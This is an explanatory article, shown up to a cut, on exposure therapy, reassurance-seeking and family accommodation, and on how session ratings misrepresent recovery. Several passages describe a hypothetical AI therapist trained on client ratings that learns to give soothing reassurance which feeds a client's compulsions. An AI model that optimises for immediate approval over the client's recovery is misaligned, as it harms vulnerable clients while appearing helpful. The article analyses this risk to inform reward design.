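# Productive discomfort in psychotherapy and the limits of session-level client ratings

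## What therapy asks of clients and what rating scales record

Psychotherapy is the treatment of mental disorders and emotional distress through regular conversation and practice with a trained therapist. Some of the best-supported methods make clients feel worse for minutes or weeks. For example, someone with a phobia approaches the thing they fear, and someone with a traumatic memory recounts it aloud. Productive discomfort is short-term distress that is part of how a treatment brings lasting improvement. It does not include distress caused by a therapist who was clumsy or chose the wrong treatment.

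Many clinics ask clients to rate each session. Clients can give a rating in a minute on the same day, whereas recovery takes weeks to show, so people may be tempted to use ratings as a measure of recovery. This matters more with an AI therapist, a conversational program that offers psychological treatment, because its developers may use the ratings to train it, and it then gives more of the kinds of replies that clients rate highly.

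### How avoidance keeps a fear going

Avoidance is anything a person does to escape or prevent distress, including rituals and requests for reassurance. It brings relief in the short run, but that relief makes the person more likely to repeat the behavior the next time the distress comes. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, where "negative" means that something is removed and "reinforcement" means that the behavior grows stronger.

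Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is the textbook case. It involves obsessions, which are intrusive, unwanted thoughts, and compulsions, which are repetitive acts that relieve the resulting distress. Kalanthroff and Wheaton (2022), in *An Integrative Model for Understanding Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, trace the standard account to a two-stage theory in which people learn a fear by association and then preserve it by escaping. *Obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a review of the condition's causes, illustrates the theory with a doorknob in a public restroom. A person touches it, catches an infection, and then fears doorknobs. Washing relieves the fear, so the person washes more. In time the fear spreads to other objects, such as toilet seats.

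Relief is only half of the mechanism. The other half is lost information, and a simple learning rule that Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues (2025), in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, apply to exposure makes it easy to see:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (what happened − old expectation)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose that a person expects contact with a doorknob to turn out as badly as −10, that nothing bad happens (0), and that α is 0.3. After one contact the expectation moves to −7, and after a second to −4.9. Now suppose the person washes at once each time. The harmless outcome has a ready explanation, the washing, and so the expectation about unwashed hands stays at −10. (Real learning is messier. Berwian and colleagues argue that people sometimes store the good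 experience as a separate, safe case and leave the old fear intact, which would help explain relapse.)

Exposure is planned, repeated contact with a feared but safe situation, memory or sensation, without escape. For OCD the usual form is exposure and response prevention, in which the client meets the trigger and refrains from the ritual. *Randomized trial of the efficacy of trial-based cognitive therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a twelve-session version. Client and therapist rank feared situations by the distress each provokes on a scale from 0 to 10. The client then faces them for up to an hour at a time, starting with the least distressing and moving to those rated 6 or 7 from the sixth session and harder ones from the ninth. Kalanthroff and Wheaton call exposure and response prevention the best-supported treatment for OCD, but report that 25–35% of patients stop early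 and that up to 20% of those who finish do not respond.

A therapist's manner affects whether a client will attempt an uncomfortable task at all. The alliance is the bond between client and therapist together with their agreement on goals and tasks. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, credit this definition to the psychologist Edward Bordin. It doesn't require comfort, since a client can intensely dislike a task and still agree that it is the right one. A therapist with a motivational style draws out the client's own reasons for changing and avoids arguing for change. A therapist with a validating style conveys that the client's feelings make sense given their history and circumstances, without necessarily sharing the client's conclusions.

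### A client asks "Am I safe?"

Suppose a client with contamination fears has touched the clinic's front door handle and not washed. Ten minutes into the session, the client asks, "Am I safe?"

One therapist reassures the client that door handles like that one do not make people ill. The client relaxes and the conversation moves on. Another therapist acknowledges how much the client wants an answer but declines to give one, and suggests that they leave the question open and watch what happens to the fear. The client agrees and is uneasy for the next twenty minutes.

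The case is hard because the reassuring reply is kind and very probably true, yet it harms this client. Asking the question serves the same purpose as washing. The answer brings relief, and the relief makes the client more likely to ask again tomorrow. This differs from sycophancy, an AI's unwarranted agreement with or flattery of its user, which would involve saying something the facts do not support. The same answer would not cause this harm to a client who lacked the information and asked for it once.

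### What the questionnaires cover

The client fills in the Session Rating Scale (SRS) at the end of a session. The form has four 10 cm lines, each running between two opposite statements (Miller, Duncan and Johnson, 2002, *Session Rating Scale (SRS V.3.0)*). The lines cover how far the client felt heard, understood and respected, whether the session dealt with what the client wanted to work on, whether the therapist's approach is a good fit, and whether the session was right overall or had something missing. The scorer measures each mark with a ruler, so a mark 6.5 cm from the left earns 6.5 points and the total runs from 0 to 40 (Andrade-González, Rodrigo-Holgado and colleagues, 2021, *Spanish Versions of the Outcome Rating Scale and the Session Rating Scale*). Clients usually complete the form with the therapist in the room, and many mark close to the top of the scale, a ceiling effect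 that makes good and very good sessions look alike.

Its companion, the Outcome Rating Scale (ORS), has the same four-line format and range, but clients complete it at the start of the session and rate their lives outside therapy: personal well-being, close relationships, work and social life, and how things are going overall. Miller, Duncan and colleagues (2003) built it as a quick substitute for a 45-item questionnaire that busy clinics had trouble getting clients to finish. In *The Outcome Rating Scale*, they acknowledged that it has no control for social desirability, the tendency to give answers that look good.

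The Working Alliance Inventory measures the alliance in more detail. *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, a study of client–therapist pairs in the Philippines, used the twelve-item short revised version, which has four items each on goals, tasks and bond. Clients rate statements such as "I feel that ___ appreciates me", where the blank stands for the therapist's name, and therapists complete a parallel form. Andrade-González and colleagues gave a similar short form to both clients and therapists after the third and eighth sessions. In CCMH's *Working Alliance Inventory*, the Center for Collegiate Mental Health describes a six-item version that clients complete routinely, before or after sessions. The center prohibits using the scores for performance or personnel evaluations, and training a program to raise its alliance score would come very close to doing that.

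Clients also fill in two questionnaires about symptoms. On the PHQ-9, they report how often each of nine symptoms of depression has bothered them over the past two weeks. The items in East London NHS Foundation Trust's *PHQ-9* (2024) include little interest or pleasure in doing things, poor sleep, and feeling like a failure. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27. The GAD-7 uses the same two-week period and answer choices for seven symptoms of anxiety, including uncontrollable worry and a feeling that something awful might happen. Its maximum total is 21, and the University of Washington's *GAD-7 Anxiety Severity* (2017) gives the thresholds for mild, moderate and severe anxiety as 5, 10 and 15.

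The English health service's talking-therapy program collects a depression measure and an anxiety measure at every session. The GAD-7 would be a poor anxiety measure for the client at the door handle. NHS England's *Service standards* recommend a dedicated obsessive-compulsive inventory instead, because the GAD-7 has no items on obsessions or compulsions. Under the same standards, patients give their opinions of their care on a separate form, which they should never complete in front of the clinician.

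### Liking a session, trusting a therapist, getting better

These forms partly separate three things that people easily confuse: whether the client liked the session, whether the client thinks well of the therapist and their shared plan, and whether the client has fewer symptoms than a month ago.

Some older and longer session forms rate comfort separately from depth and usefulness. Johnson's *Session Rating Form* (2012), a ten-item sheet first written in 1994, has one item for whether the session was smooth and comfortable or rough and uncomfortable, and others for whether it got to the heart of things, whether it helped, and whether the client approved of the tasks. The client who sat with the doubt could rate the same session both "rough" and "deep". The Session Evaluation Questionnaire, a set of 21 adjective pairs, also has separate scales for depth and smoothness. *The Role of Subjective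 Well-Being in Therapist Responsiveness and Session Evaluation* gives "worthless–valuable" as an example from the depth scale and "tense–relaxed" as one from the smoothness scale. Johnson also co-wrote the four-item Session Rating Scale (SRS), which is designed to measure the alliance and has no separate item for comfort, so a client who leaves feeling soothed can record that only in the general marks.

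Scores on the Session Rating Scale (SRS) are less closely related to symptoms than to the working alliance. The review *The Psychometric Properties of the Session Rating Scale* reports that the SRS correlates at .57 to .65 with the Working Alliance Inventory, but at only .29 with the Outcome Rating Scale.

The table below follows the two therapists over time. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are based on each therapist answering in the same way for twelve weeks, since one reply would not decide the outcome.

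| Measure (illustrative scores) | Therapist who reassures | Therapist who helps the client stay with the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Client's rating of the reply, at once (1 to 5) | 5 | 2 |
| Session Rating Scale, end of session (0 to 40) | 38 | 34 |
| GAD-7 after twelve weeks (15 at the start) | 14 | 7 |
| Daily washing after twelve weeks (90 minutes at the start) | 100 minutes | 25 minutes |

The middle of the table is uncertain. If the client understood why the second therapist withheld an answer, the session might well score 38 too, since the client could honestly mark the approach as a good fit. If the therapist explained nothing, it might score 25, and the client might not return. The discomfort at the top of the right-hand column also doesn't guarantee the result at the bottom, as the failure rates for exposure show.

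### Three places to attach a reward

An AI system that learns by reinforcement produces a reply, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts so that highly rewarded replies become more frequent. That number could come from any level of the table. A turn-level reward, such as the 5 or the 2, is for a single reply. A session-level reward, such as an SRS total, is for a whole conversation. A delayed reward comes from a measure taken weeks later, such as a symptom questionnaire at week twelve. Myopic training credits an action only with its immediate reward, so under turn-level ratings the rise in washing would not count.

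Training with turn-level reward also creates a cycle of reinforcement like the disorder's. Relief reinforces the client's requests for reassurance, the client's gratitude reinforces the program's reassurance, and each makes the other more frequent. The studies that test whether real ratings behave as they do in the table report their results in a few standard statistics.

### How to read the numbers

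A correlation describes how closely two measures go together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of .278 between the alliance and the outcome of face-to-face therapy, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values that fit the data) from .256 to .299. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, here about 8%. If both measures follow bell curves, about 59 in 100 clients with an above-average alliance would have an above-average outcome, compared with 41 in 100 of the rest. This tendency is real, but it is a weak basis for predicting any one client's outcome. The correlation also doesn't establish that a better alliance improves outcomes, because clients who are already improving may think better of their therapists.

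A standardized effect size, usually written d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their average. Researchers use it to compare results from questionnaires with different ranges. In the 2003 ORS study, clients averaged 19.6 points on entering treatment, and a comparison group, mostly graduate students, averaged 28.0. The 8.4-point gap is about one standard deviation, so d is about 1. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Researchers can also convert a correlation into d, and the alliance correlation of .278 becomes a d of .579.

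The clients in that ORS study rose to 25.7 points by the end of treatment, but the rise alone is not evidence that the therapy worked, because people tend to seek help at a low point and some would have improved without it. The comparison group held steady, but it had started out well, so it doesn't show how distressed people fare without treatment. A randomized trial assigns treatments by chance, so the groups differ at the outset only by chance, and a later difference larger than chance would produce is evidence that the treatment caused it. The result is an average for the whole treatment, so it can hide clients who got worse and doesn't show which parts of the treatment helped. If many people leave one group early, comparing only those who remain can mislead, so careful trials count everyone in their assigned group.

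The evidence below is grouped by study design because each design suits a different part of the question. A laboratory experiment can isolate a single ingredient, such as a reassuring answer, but it rarely lasts long enough to observe recovery. Trials can follow whole treatments for months, but they seldom show which moments produced the change. Measurements at every session can show a within-person effect, meaning a link between changes in one client over time, which comparisons between clients cannot show. Health-service records cover large numbers of ordinary patients but lack random assignment. Only experiments that train chatbots on user ratings directly test what a program learns from those ratings.

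## Experiments on exposure therapy and the role of distress

Exposure therapy usually frightens clients and usually helps them, but the fear may not cause the benefit. Therapists should want a good deal of distress if it causes the benefit, but should look for ways to get the same result with less if it only accompanies the cause. Researchers have tried to find out which is true by varying how exposure is done, for instance by deliberately raising clients' fear or by keeping them in a situation until their fear falls.

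### Two theories of how exposure works

Emotional processing theory, which the psychologist Edna Foa and colleagues have developed since the 1980s, treats a fear as a network in memory. The network links a situation (a crowded bus), the body's response (a racing heart) and a meaning ("I may faint"). *Instructed increase in fear activation during exposure exercises does not enhance treatment* (Richter, Hamm and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under the theory, exposure must first activate the network and then supply information that doesn't fit it. In the original version, that information came mainly from the fall in fear itself. The client stays on the bus, the fear subsides, and the bus seems less dangerous. Psychologists call this fall within-session habituation, and a lower level of fear at the next session between-session habituation. Foa's later version gives less weight to the fall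 within a session and more to evidence against the feared meaning. It also allows that too much fear can prevent a client from taking in anything new.

Inhibitory learning theory starts from the observation that fears often return after successful treatment. It proposes that during exposure the client forms a second memory ("I rode the bus and did not faint") that competes with the old one ("buses make me faint") rather than erasing it. The new memory is tied to the circumstances in which the client formed it, so the fear may return in an unfamiliar place. Surprise (the prediction error of the learning rule) drives the new learning. Fear need not fall during the session, so someone could be terrified for the whole ride and still learn that they didn't faint.

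Both theories predict distress during exposure. Fear is a necessary step in emotional processing theory, but it is closer to a by-product in inhibitory learning theory. In the latter, a client must expect harm in order to be surprised when it doesn't happen, and people who expect harm are usually afraid.

### How comfort could reduce learning

The learning rule in the previous section dealt with one feared object at a time. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a version in 1972 that handles several cues at once:

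change in each cue's value = α × (what happened − sum of the values of all cues present)

Let harm count as 1 and no harm as 0. Suppose that a client's expectation of harm from a door handle is 0.8 and that the learning rate α is 0.3. After one harmless contact, the expectation becomes:

0.8 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.56

Now add a safety signal, which is anything the client takes as protection, such as a bottle of hand sanitizer in a pocket. Give it a value of −0.5, negative because it leads the client to expect no harm. The total expectation is now only 0.3, so a harmless outcome is less of a surprise, and the handle's value falls less:

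0.8 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.3) = 0.71

The rule also lowers the sanitizer's value, from −0.5 to −0.59, so in effect the client gives the sanitizer part of the credit for the good outcome. The gap widens as the exposures continue.

| Harmless exposures so far | Harm expected from the handle, no safety signal | Harm expected from the handle, learned with the signal present | Total expectation while the signal is present |
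|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

With the sanitizer present, the handle's value never drops below 0.65, however many exposures the client completes. At that value the total expectation is zero, so nothing surprises the client, who feels calm with the sanitizer but almost as afraid as ever without it.

Some therapists act on this reasoning. *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD* (Kooistra, Schoorl and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with people who had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which the therapist would leave the room during an exercise if being alone made the feared outcome seem more likely to the patient. The arithmetic is still only a model with invented values. It lowers a single number, whereas inhibitory learning theory holds that the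 old memory stays intact when a new one forms. Trials are needed to show whether bigger surprises help real patients.

### Raising fear on purpose

The most direct way to test whether distress helps exposure therapy work is to increase it. Richter's team did this at five German outpatient clinics with 124 people who had panic disorder and agoraphobia, a fear of places such as buses and crowds. Everyone received twelve sessions of about 100 minutes over nine weeks, followed by two booster sessions. The treatments differed only in the five sessions in which patients went out to face feared places. In those sessions, half of the patients also had to increase their own fear, for example by hyperventilating or identifying the catastrophe they expected, and to do so again whenever their fear fell by two points on a ten-point scale.

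The instructions raised fear in the exercises that therapists tailored to each patient, where initial fear averaged 4.2 in the added-fear group and 2.7 in the standard group. On two bus rides that everyone took, the groups' fear did not differ. The added fear did not improve outcomes. Right after treatment, the added-fear group had improved less on two of the four main measures, a clinician's rating of overall severity (d = 0.46) and a questionnaire on panic and agoraphobia (d = 0.36). Four months later, the groups did not differ on any of the four. Patients who reported more fear during the first bus ride or the tailored exercises did no better than those who reported less.

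This is good evidence that more fear isn't better, but weaker evidence that fear is unnecessary, because the standard group was afraid too. The temporary disadvantage of added fear is also less certain than its lack of advantage, because Richter and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the chance of a false positive.

A 1997 trial by Michelle Craske and colleagues seems to contradict the German trial. It found that patients with the same diagnosis did better when exposure was combined with exercises that provoked bodily symptoms than when it was combined with breathing training. But breathing training gives patients a way to calm down, which could act as a safety signal, so the result may reflect a drawback of breathing training rather than a benefit of the extra fear. Also, both groups in the German trial had already practiced provoking bodily symptoms before they went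 out, so that trial tested only the effect of adding those exercises in the feared places.

### Waiting for fear to fall

If clients improve because their fear falls during exposure, therapists should keep them in the feared situation until it does. Michael Treanor and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested that advice in a trial published in 2025. They randomly assigned 89 adults with social anxiety disorder or panic disorder to one of two treatments, each with nine weekly sessions. *Positive and negative affect influence learning during exposure therapy* (Rosenberg, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) describes both treatments. In the habituation treatment, clients repeated an exposure until their fear had halved or 45 minutes had passed, then did the same exercise at home. In the extinction-learning treatment, clients named a specific harm, such as fainting or an openly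 hostile remark, and rated how likely it was. They then tested the prediction and rated the likelihood again. For homework, they varied the setting.

According to Simply Psychology's *New Exposure Therapy Focus Improves Anxiety Treatment*, the extinction learning and habituation treatments did equally well on the primary outcomes, interviewer-rated distress and self-reported symptoms at follow-up. Self-reported anxiety fell faster with extinction learning. Immediately after treatment, 43% of that group had a clinically significant improvement in self-reported anxiety, compared with 13% of the habituation group. Clients in extinction learning spent about 11 minutes of each session in exposure, compared with 28 in the habituation group.

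The gap between 43% and 13% is large, but it comes from a secondary analysis of self-reports by people who knew which treatment they were getting. The treatments also differed in several respects, including how much the exercises varied. The trial does show that the habituation group gained no measurable advantage from its longer exposures. It is unclear whether extinction learning was less unpleasant, since eleven minutes of testing one's worst fear may be harder than half an hour of waiting for a milder one to pass, and clients in the extinction-learning group rated the likelihood of harm before and after each exposure, not their fear.

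In a later analysis of the same trial, Rosenberg and colleagues examined a more diffuse kind of distress. Among people who initially thought harm was likely, those who had felt more nervous, guilty or sad over the past month revised their expectations less. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but it does not support the idea that a client's misery is a sign of learning.

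Evidence from OCD is more favorable to habituation. Elsner, Jacobi and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanisms of exposure and response prevention in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, followed 110 patients at a university clinic in Berlin. Each patient's first exposure was a medium-difficulty task lasting exactly 45 minutes, with a distress rating every three minutes. The patient repeated the same task one to four days later. Patients whose distress fell further during the first exposure had a larger drop in symptoms after twenty sessions. Each additional point of decline on the ten-point distress scale was associated with about four more percentage points of symptom improvement.

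However, the fall in distress did not predict which patients reached remission. Remission was more likely when distress at the end of the first exposure was lower than the patient had predicted, and each point of difference roughly doubled the odds. In the repeat session, the fall in distress did not predict any outcome, and ending with less distress than predicted was associated with lower odds of remission. Elsner and colleagues suggest that patients who were still overestimating their distress had not learned enough from the first exposure. That may be right, but only 17 patients reached remission and the model had twelve predictors, so the estimate for any one predictor is unreliable.

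The Los Angeles and Berlin results are compatible if a fall in distress is a sign of learning rather than its cause. People who learn quickly will often calm down quickly, so falling distress goes with improvement, but continuing an exposure until distress falls does not produce the learning. *Traditional Exposure Therapy Versus the Inhibitory Learning Approach* (Nadel, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared habituation-based and inhibitory-learning exposure in 1,328 people with OCD and also found no significant difference in response rates.

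### Revising the expectation of harm

The largest study of the learning itself is *Change of Threat Expectancy as Mechanism of Exposure-Based Psychotherapy for Anxiety Disorders* (Pittig, Heinig and colleagues, 2022), which analyzed 8,484 records that patients in a German trial filled in before and after exposure exercises. Before an exercise, patients wrote down the harm they feared and rated its likelihood from 0 to 100%. Afterwards they rated how far it had occurred and how likely it would be if they did the same thing again. The researchers used these ratings to estimate a learning rate for each patient, using the rule for a single cue. A patient who puts the chance of a heart attack at 60%, doesn't have one, and then puts the chance next time at 21% has a learning rate of 0.65, which was the average in the study. A quarter of patients had rates below 0.5, and another quarter were above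 0.83.

For 605 patients, the researchers could compare these figures with the change in symptoms. The size of the surprise did not predict improvement (regression coefficient 0.05), but the amount by which patients revised their expectations did (0.24), and the learning rate predicted it best (0.36). Two patients can be equally surprised by a bus ride and revise their expectations by different amounts. This weakens the simplest advice therapists have drawn from inhibitory learning theory, which is to make the surprise as large as possible. However, the finding is a correlation, and a high learning rate may simply mark patients who were going to recover anyway.

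In the same records, patients revised their expectations more when a therapist was beside them than when they did exercises alone. If a therapist's presence worked as a safety signal, like the sanitizer, they should have revised them less. Patients also expected more harm before guided exercises than before exercises they did alone. Therapists may have kept the most frightening exercises for their own sessions, but their presence at least did not prevent patients from learning.

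Two experiments manipulated expectations directly, with conflicting results. Kooistra and colleagues gave 60 people with PTSD a single 90-minute session. Half of them stated what they feared would happen if they recounted the trauma, such as fainting or losing control, and checked after each exercise whether it had. The feared event did not occur in 92% of exercises. The others recounted the trauma repeatedly for an hour, without discussing predictions. A week later, both groups had fewer symptoms and responded with less fear to a recorded description of their trauma, with no difference between the groups. Concern about threatening outcomes fell further in the group that had tested predictions, and this fall appeared to account for some of the improvement in symptoms. With 60 participants, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, and one week may have been too short for slower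 effects to appear.

The other experiment was larger and had a clearer result. In *Cognitive restructuring before exposure therapy or behavioral experiments* (2025), 249 adults with a marked fear of public speaking had one intensive exposure session in one of three forms. Some tested their predictions by speaking and reviewed the results afterwards. Others worked with a therapist to lower their predictions before speaking. The rest spoke without explicitly working on their expectations. Both forms that addressed expectations reduced anxiety more than plain exposure did. Testing predictions did slightly better than lowering them beforehand, but the difference could be due to chance.

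The Rescorla-Wagner rule can accommodate that small difference, even though lowering a prediction in advance leaves less room for surprise. If discussion takes the expectation from 0.8 to 0.5 and a harmless speech follows, the rule gives 0.5 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.35, which is lower than the 0.56 that exposure alone achieves, despite the smaller surprise. This works only if the client now believes something different about speaking in public. If the client's confidence rests on the therapist's word, that word acts like the sanitizer, so repeated reassurance needs separate discussion.

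The two experiments differ in diagnosis, sample size and the kind of harm people feared, so neither refutes the other. *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy* (2025), a study of 268 patients with panic disorder and agoraphobia, fits the broader pattern. Patients tended to overestimate how afraid they would be. A fall in these predictions was associated with a better outcome, but patients could improve without disproving an excessive prediction.

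Exposure cannot disprove some fears. *Extinction and beyond* (2024), a paper on the treatment of OCD, gives the fear of going to Hell as an example. Elsner and colleagues mention the fear of getting cancer in ten years, and point out that going home to check whether the house is on fire closely resembles a compulsion. The client at the door handle has a similar problem, since an infection might take days to appear. A more useful prediction for that client might be "I won't be able to stand not knowing", which the client can test in twenty uneasy minutes.

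Just under half of patients have a clinically significant reduction in anxiety after exposure-based therapy, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Exposure Therapy Challenges Patient Expectations*. The psychologist Kristen Benito told the association that a decade or more of advances in understanding exposure had not consistently led to better treatments.

### How often clients get worse first

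Many clinicians avoid exposure therapy for PTSD because they fear it will make symptoms worse. Their worry is reasonable, since patients must recall in detail something they have spent years trying not to think about.

Purnell, Graham and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of PTSD symptoms at mid-treatment*, examined whether trauma-focused treatment makes symptoms worse by its midpoint. They pooled 23 randomized trials that compared it with another therapy, usual care or a waiting list. At the midpoint, the trauma-focused groups had, if anything, slightly fewer PTSD symptoms (g = −0.16, where g is a version of d adjusted for small samples and a minus sign means fewer symptoms). The confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.03, so there may have been no difference. By the end of treatment, the advantage had grown to −0.57. Depression was already lower at the midpoint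 (−0.23).

So the average client does not get worse over the first half of treatment, but the average could hide a minority who do. Measures taken at the midpoint would also miss clients who felt worse in the second week and recovered by the sixth. About 22% of the people who entered these trials did not complete the mid-treatment measures, and some of them may have left because they felt worse. But Purnell and colleagues cite one study in which people who dropped out of exposure were no more likely to have worsened than those who stayed.

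Weekly measurements fill part of the gap. *Sudden losses and sudden gains during a DBT-PTSD treatment* (Krüger, Ehring and colleagues, 2014) reports on 74 women with PTSD after childhood sexual abuse. Therapists would consider most of them hard to treat because they had several other problems. Thirty-six entered a twelve-week residential program that combined exposure with skills for managing emotions, while the other 38 went on a waiting list and could have any other treatment. The researchers defined a sudden loss as a one-week rise of at least seven points on a 51-point symptom scale that was also at least a quarter of the previous score and was followed by weeks of clearly higher scores than in the weeks before.

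During those twelve weeks, one woman in the program had a sudden loss (3%), compared with three on the waiting list (8%). She did not end up worse than she had started. Sudden gains, defined the same way in the opposite direction, were more common in the program: nine women had one over the full 24 weeks of measurement, compared with two on the waiting list. There were too few losses to show that treatment protects against them. The definition also counts only lasting changes, so it excludes a bad week that passes. Still, the study makes it unlikely that exposure often sets off a long deterioration, even in this group.

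In other studies, reviewed by Krüger and colleagues, some patients had a temporary rise in symptoms too large to be normal fluctuation, but they benefited from treatment about as much as the other patients did. Postponing treatment also carries risks. In one trial of treatment for survivors of childhood abuse, PTSD symptoms rose in 5% of treated patients and 25% of those on the waiting list.

Most of the discomfort of exposure seems to pass within minutes. In the German panic trial, average fear in both groups was below 2 out of 10 by the end of an exercise. A client could therefore rate the same session quite differently at the peak of fear than when leaving.

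### What this means for a reward

The German trial suggests that if a developer rewarded an AI therapist for provoking distress, on the theory that good therapy hurts, clients would feel more fear and recover no better. The AI would also receive the same reward for fear that teaches a client something as for distress caused by a careless remark.

A program rewarded for the fall in distress can produce a larger fall by making the client more frightened to begin with, although this reward looks safer and the Berlin study gives it some support. In the tailored exercises of the German trial, fear dropped by about 2.5 points in the added-fear group (from 4.2 to 1.8) and by about 1.4 in the standard group (from 2.7 to 1.3). Yet the added-fear group did no better at four months and somewhat worse right after treatment. A program could also earn the same reward by encouraging the client to wash,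 which would lower distress but give the client practice in avoidance.

A revised expectation of harm is a better candidate than either, because it is closer to what the client needs to learn. But it can still have the problem shown in the table. A client with sanitizer in a pocket could honestly report that touching the handle seems perfectly safe, even though the handle's own value had stayed at 0.65. The question would have to be about touching it alone and without protection, and the answer would be more convincing if the client then did it.

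Even a delayed reward depends on when symptoms are measured. Symptom scores taken right after the German treatment would have favored standard exposure on two measures, but those taken four months later would have favored neither version.

### From trial protocols to ordinary practice

The experiments by Richter, Treanor and Kooistra, and the one on public speaking, all compared different forms of exposure. They can help a therapist who has already decided to use exposure, but they do not measure what clients lose when a therapist offers a soothing conversation instead, as is common in ordinary practice. Purnell and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 60% of clinicians in the English health service said they used trauma-focused cognitive behavioral therapy, and a study of a US veterans' clinic in which only 13% of a sample began any trauma-focused treatment.

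Trial patients and trial therapists are also unusual. The German panic trial excluded people with current suicidal intent, alcohol dependence or borderline personality disorder, and anyone taking medication for depression or anxiety. Its therapists attended a three-day workshop and recorded role-plays, and only those who performed well enough treated patients. An AI therapist open to the public would meet many people like those the trial excluded, and there might be no one able to notice that an exercise was going badly.

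A protocol also specifies when exposure starts, how long an exercise lasts, and sometimes what to do when a client hesitates, all of which a therapist would otherwise have to decide. In the German trial, if a patient's willingness to repeat an exercise was below 80%, the therapist explored the reasons before going on. Because everyone in a group followed the same rule, the results cannot show whether the rule was good, or whether a particular client should have stopped sooner on a particular day. They also cannot show whether clients think less of a therapist who begins exposure, because that would require ratings from every session.

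## Studies of reassurance and family accommodation

A relative, a doctor or a chatbot may offer an anxious person a comforting answer instead of helping them face a fear. Studies of reassurance examine the effects of doing this.

### The reassurance cycle

Wang's (2026) Leiden University thesis, *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, describes the standard clinical account of reassurance-seeking as a loop. A person has a doubt ("Did that door handle infect me?") and asks someone else about it. The answer brings relief, but the certainty fades, the doubt returns, and the person asks again.

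Negative reinforcement explains why people ask for reassurance again, but not why the certainty it gives them fades. One explanation is intolerance of uncertainty. No answer satisfies a person who can't bear "probably fine", because nobody can rule out every possibility. Another is that the answer acts as a safety signal, like hand sanitizer for someone who fears germs, so the person never finds out that they already knew enough to judge for themselves. Wang adds, citing the psychologist Stanley Rachman, that reassurance tends to lose its effect over time, so people need more of it for the same relief.

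Brynjar Halldórsson and Paul Salkovskis interviewed people with OCD and people with health anxiety, an excessive fear of illness, for *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* Both groups said they asked for reassurance in response to unwanted thoughts, doubts or bodily sensations that they took as signs of danger. Both found asking hard to resist and time-consuming. Some people also wanted to pass on responsibility, which may be why they ask questions they could answer themselves. For example, someone might ask a spouse whether the stove is off so that a fire would not be only their own fault.

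### How relatives become involved

Family accommodation occurs when relatives become involved in a person's symptoms, for example by answering the same question many times, joining in rituals, or helping the person avoid triggers. Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* (2020) describes parents who speak for a child with social phobia or sleep beside a child who fears separation.

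Researchers usually measure accommodation with a version of the Family Accommodation Scale, which records how often each behavior occurred over the past week or month. In some versions a clinician interviews the relative, and in others the relative or patient fills in a form. *Pooled frequency meta-analysis of family-accommodation (FA) in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD)* (Pellegrini, Tardivo and colleagues, 2025) combined 39 studies of 3,666 caregivers in total. About 93% of caregivers accommodated in some way at least once a week, and 48% did so daily. Reassurance was the most common form, with 65% of caregivers giving it at least weekly and 30% daily.

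Clinicians accommodate too, according to Pellegrini and colleagues. They may avoid a trigger or change a treatment decision to spare the patient distress or protect rapport. A clinic that judged therapists by session ratings would give them another reason to accommodate patients.

### Accommodation and severity

People with more severe OCD tend to have relatives who accommodate more. In *Family accommodation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2024), Hermida-Barros and colleagues pooled 108 studies of 8,928 people and found a correlation of .42, so the two measures share about 18% of their variation. Accommodation could be making the symptoms worse, but worse symptoms could just as plausibly be leading relatives to accommodate more. A child who is screaming that their food is contaminated is likely to get more reassurance than one who is mildly worried.

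Two other results from the same analysis favor the opposite explanation, that symptoms drive accommodation. The level of accommodation before treatment did not predict how much patients improved. Accommodation also fell sharply after individual cognitive behavioral therapy (g = 2.00), more than after family-focused therapy (g = 1.17), which may be because relatives accommodate less once the patient is better. Pellegrini and colleagues go further and call accommodation a by-product of OCD and a natural response to it, and they warn against blaming families.

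However, neither result rules out harm from accommodation. If treatment reduces accommodation, that could erase any link between the starting level of accommodation and the outcome. The two g values come from different studies, so comparing them is not a fair test of the treatments. Pellegrini and colleagues found no relation between the frequency of accommodation and average severity, but they compared whole studies rather than individual families. Their overall measure also counts any accommodating behavior, so a relative who answers one question a week counts the same as one who answers fifty.

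### What happens after an answer

An experiment could separate cause from effect by giving some anxious people an answer, withholding it from others, and counting how often each group asked again. Leonhart and Radomsky's 2019 experiment, which Wang cites, instead manipulated how responsible people felt for preventing harm, and found that those who were led to feel more responsible sought more reassurance. This helps explain why people ask, but it doesn't show how an answer affects them.

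*Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient* is an observational study of how reassurance affected cancer patients in remission. About a third of the patients had beliefs and worries typical of health anxiety, and their doctors almost always reassured them that new symptoms were not sinister. Anxiety fell briefly after the consultation whatever form the reassurance took, but from a week later onward, some forms were followed by increased anxiety.

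Nobody assigned patients to a form of reassurance, and doctors may have reassured the most worried patients differently, so what the doctors said may not have caused the later increase. Still, a reward based on patients' anxiety as they left the room would have favored every kind of reassurance.

### Treating the parents instead of the child

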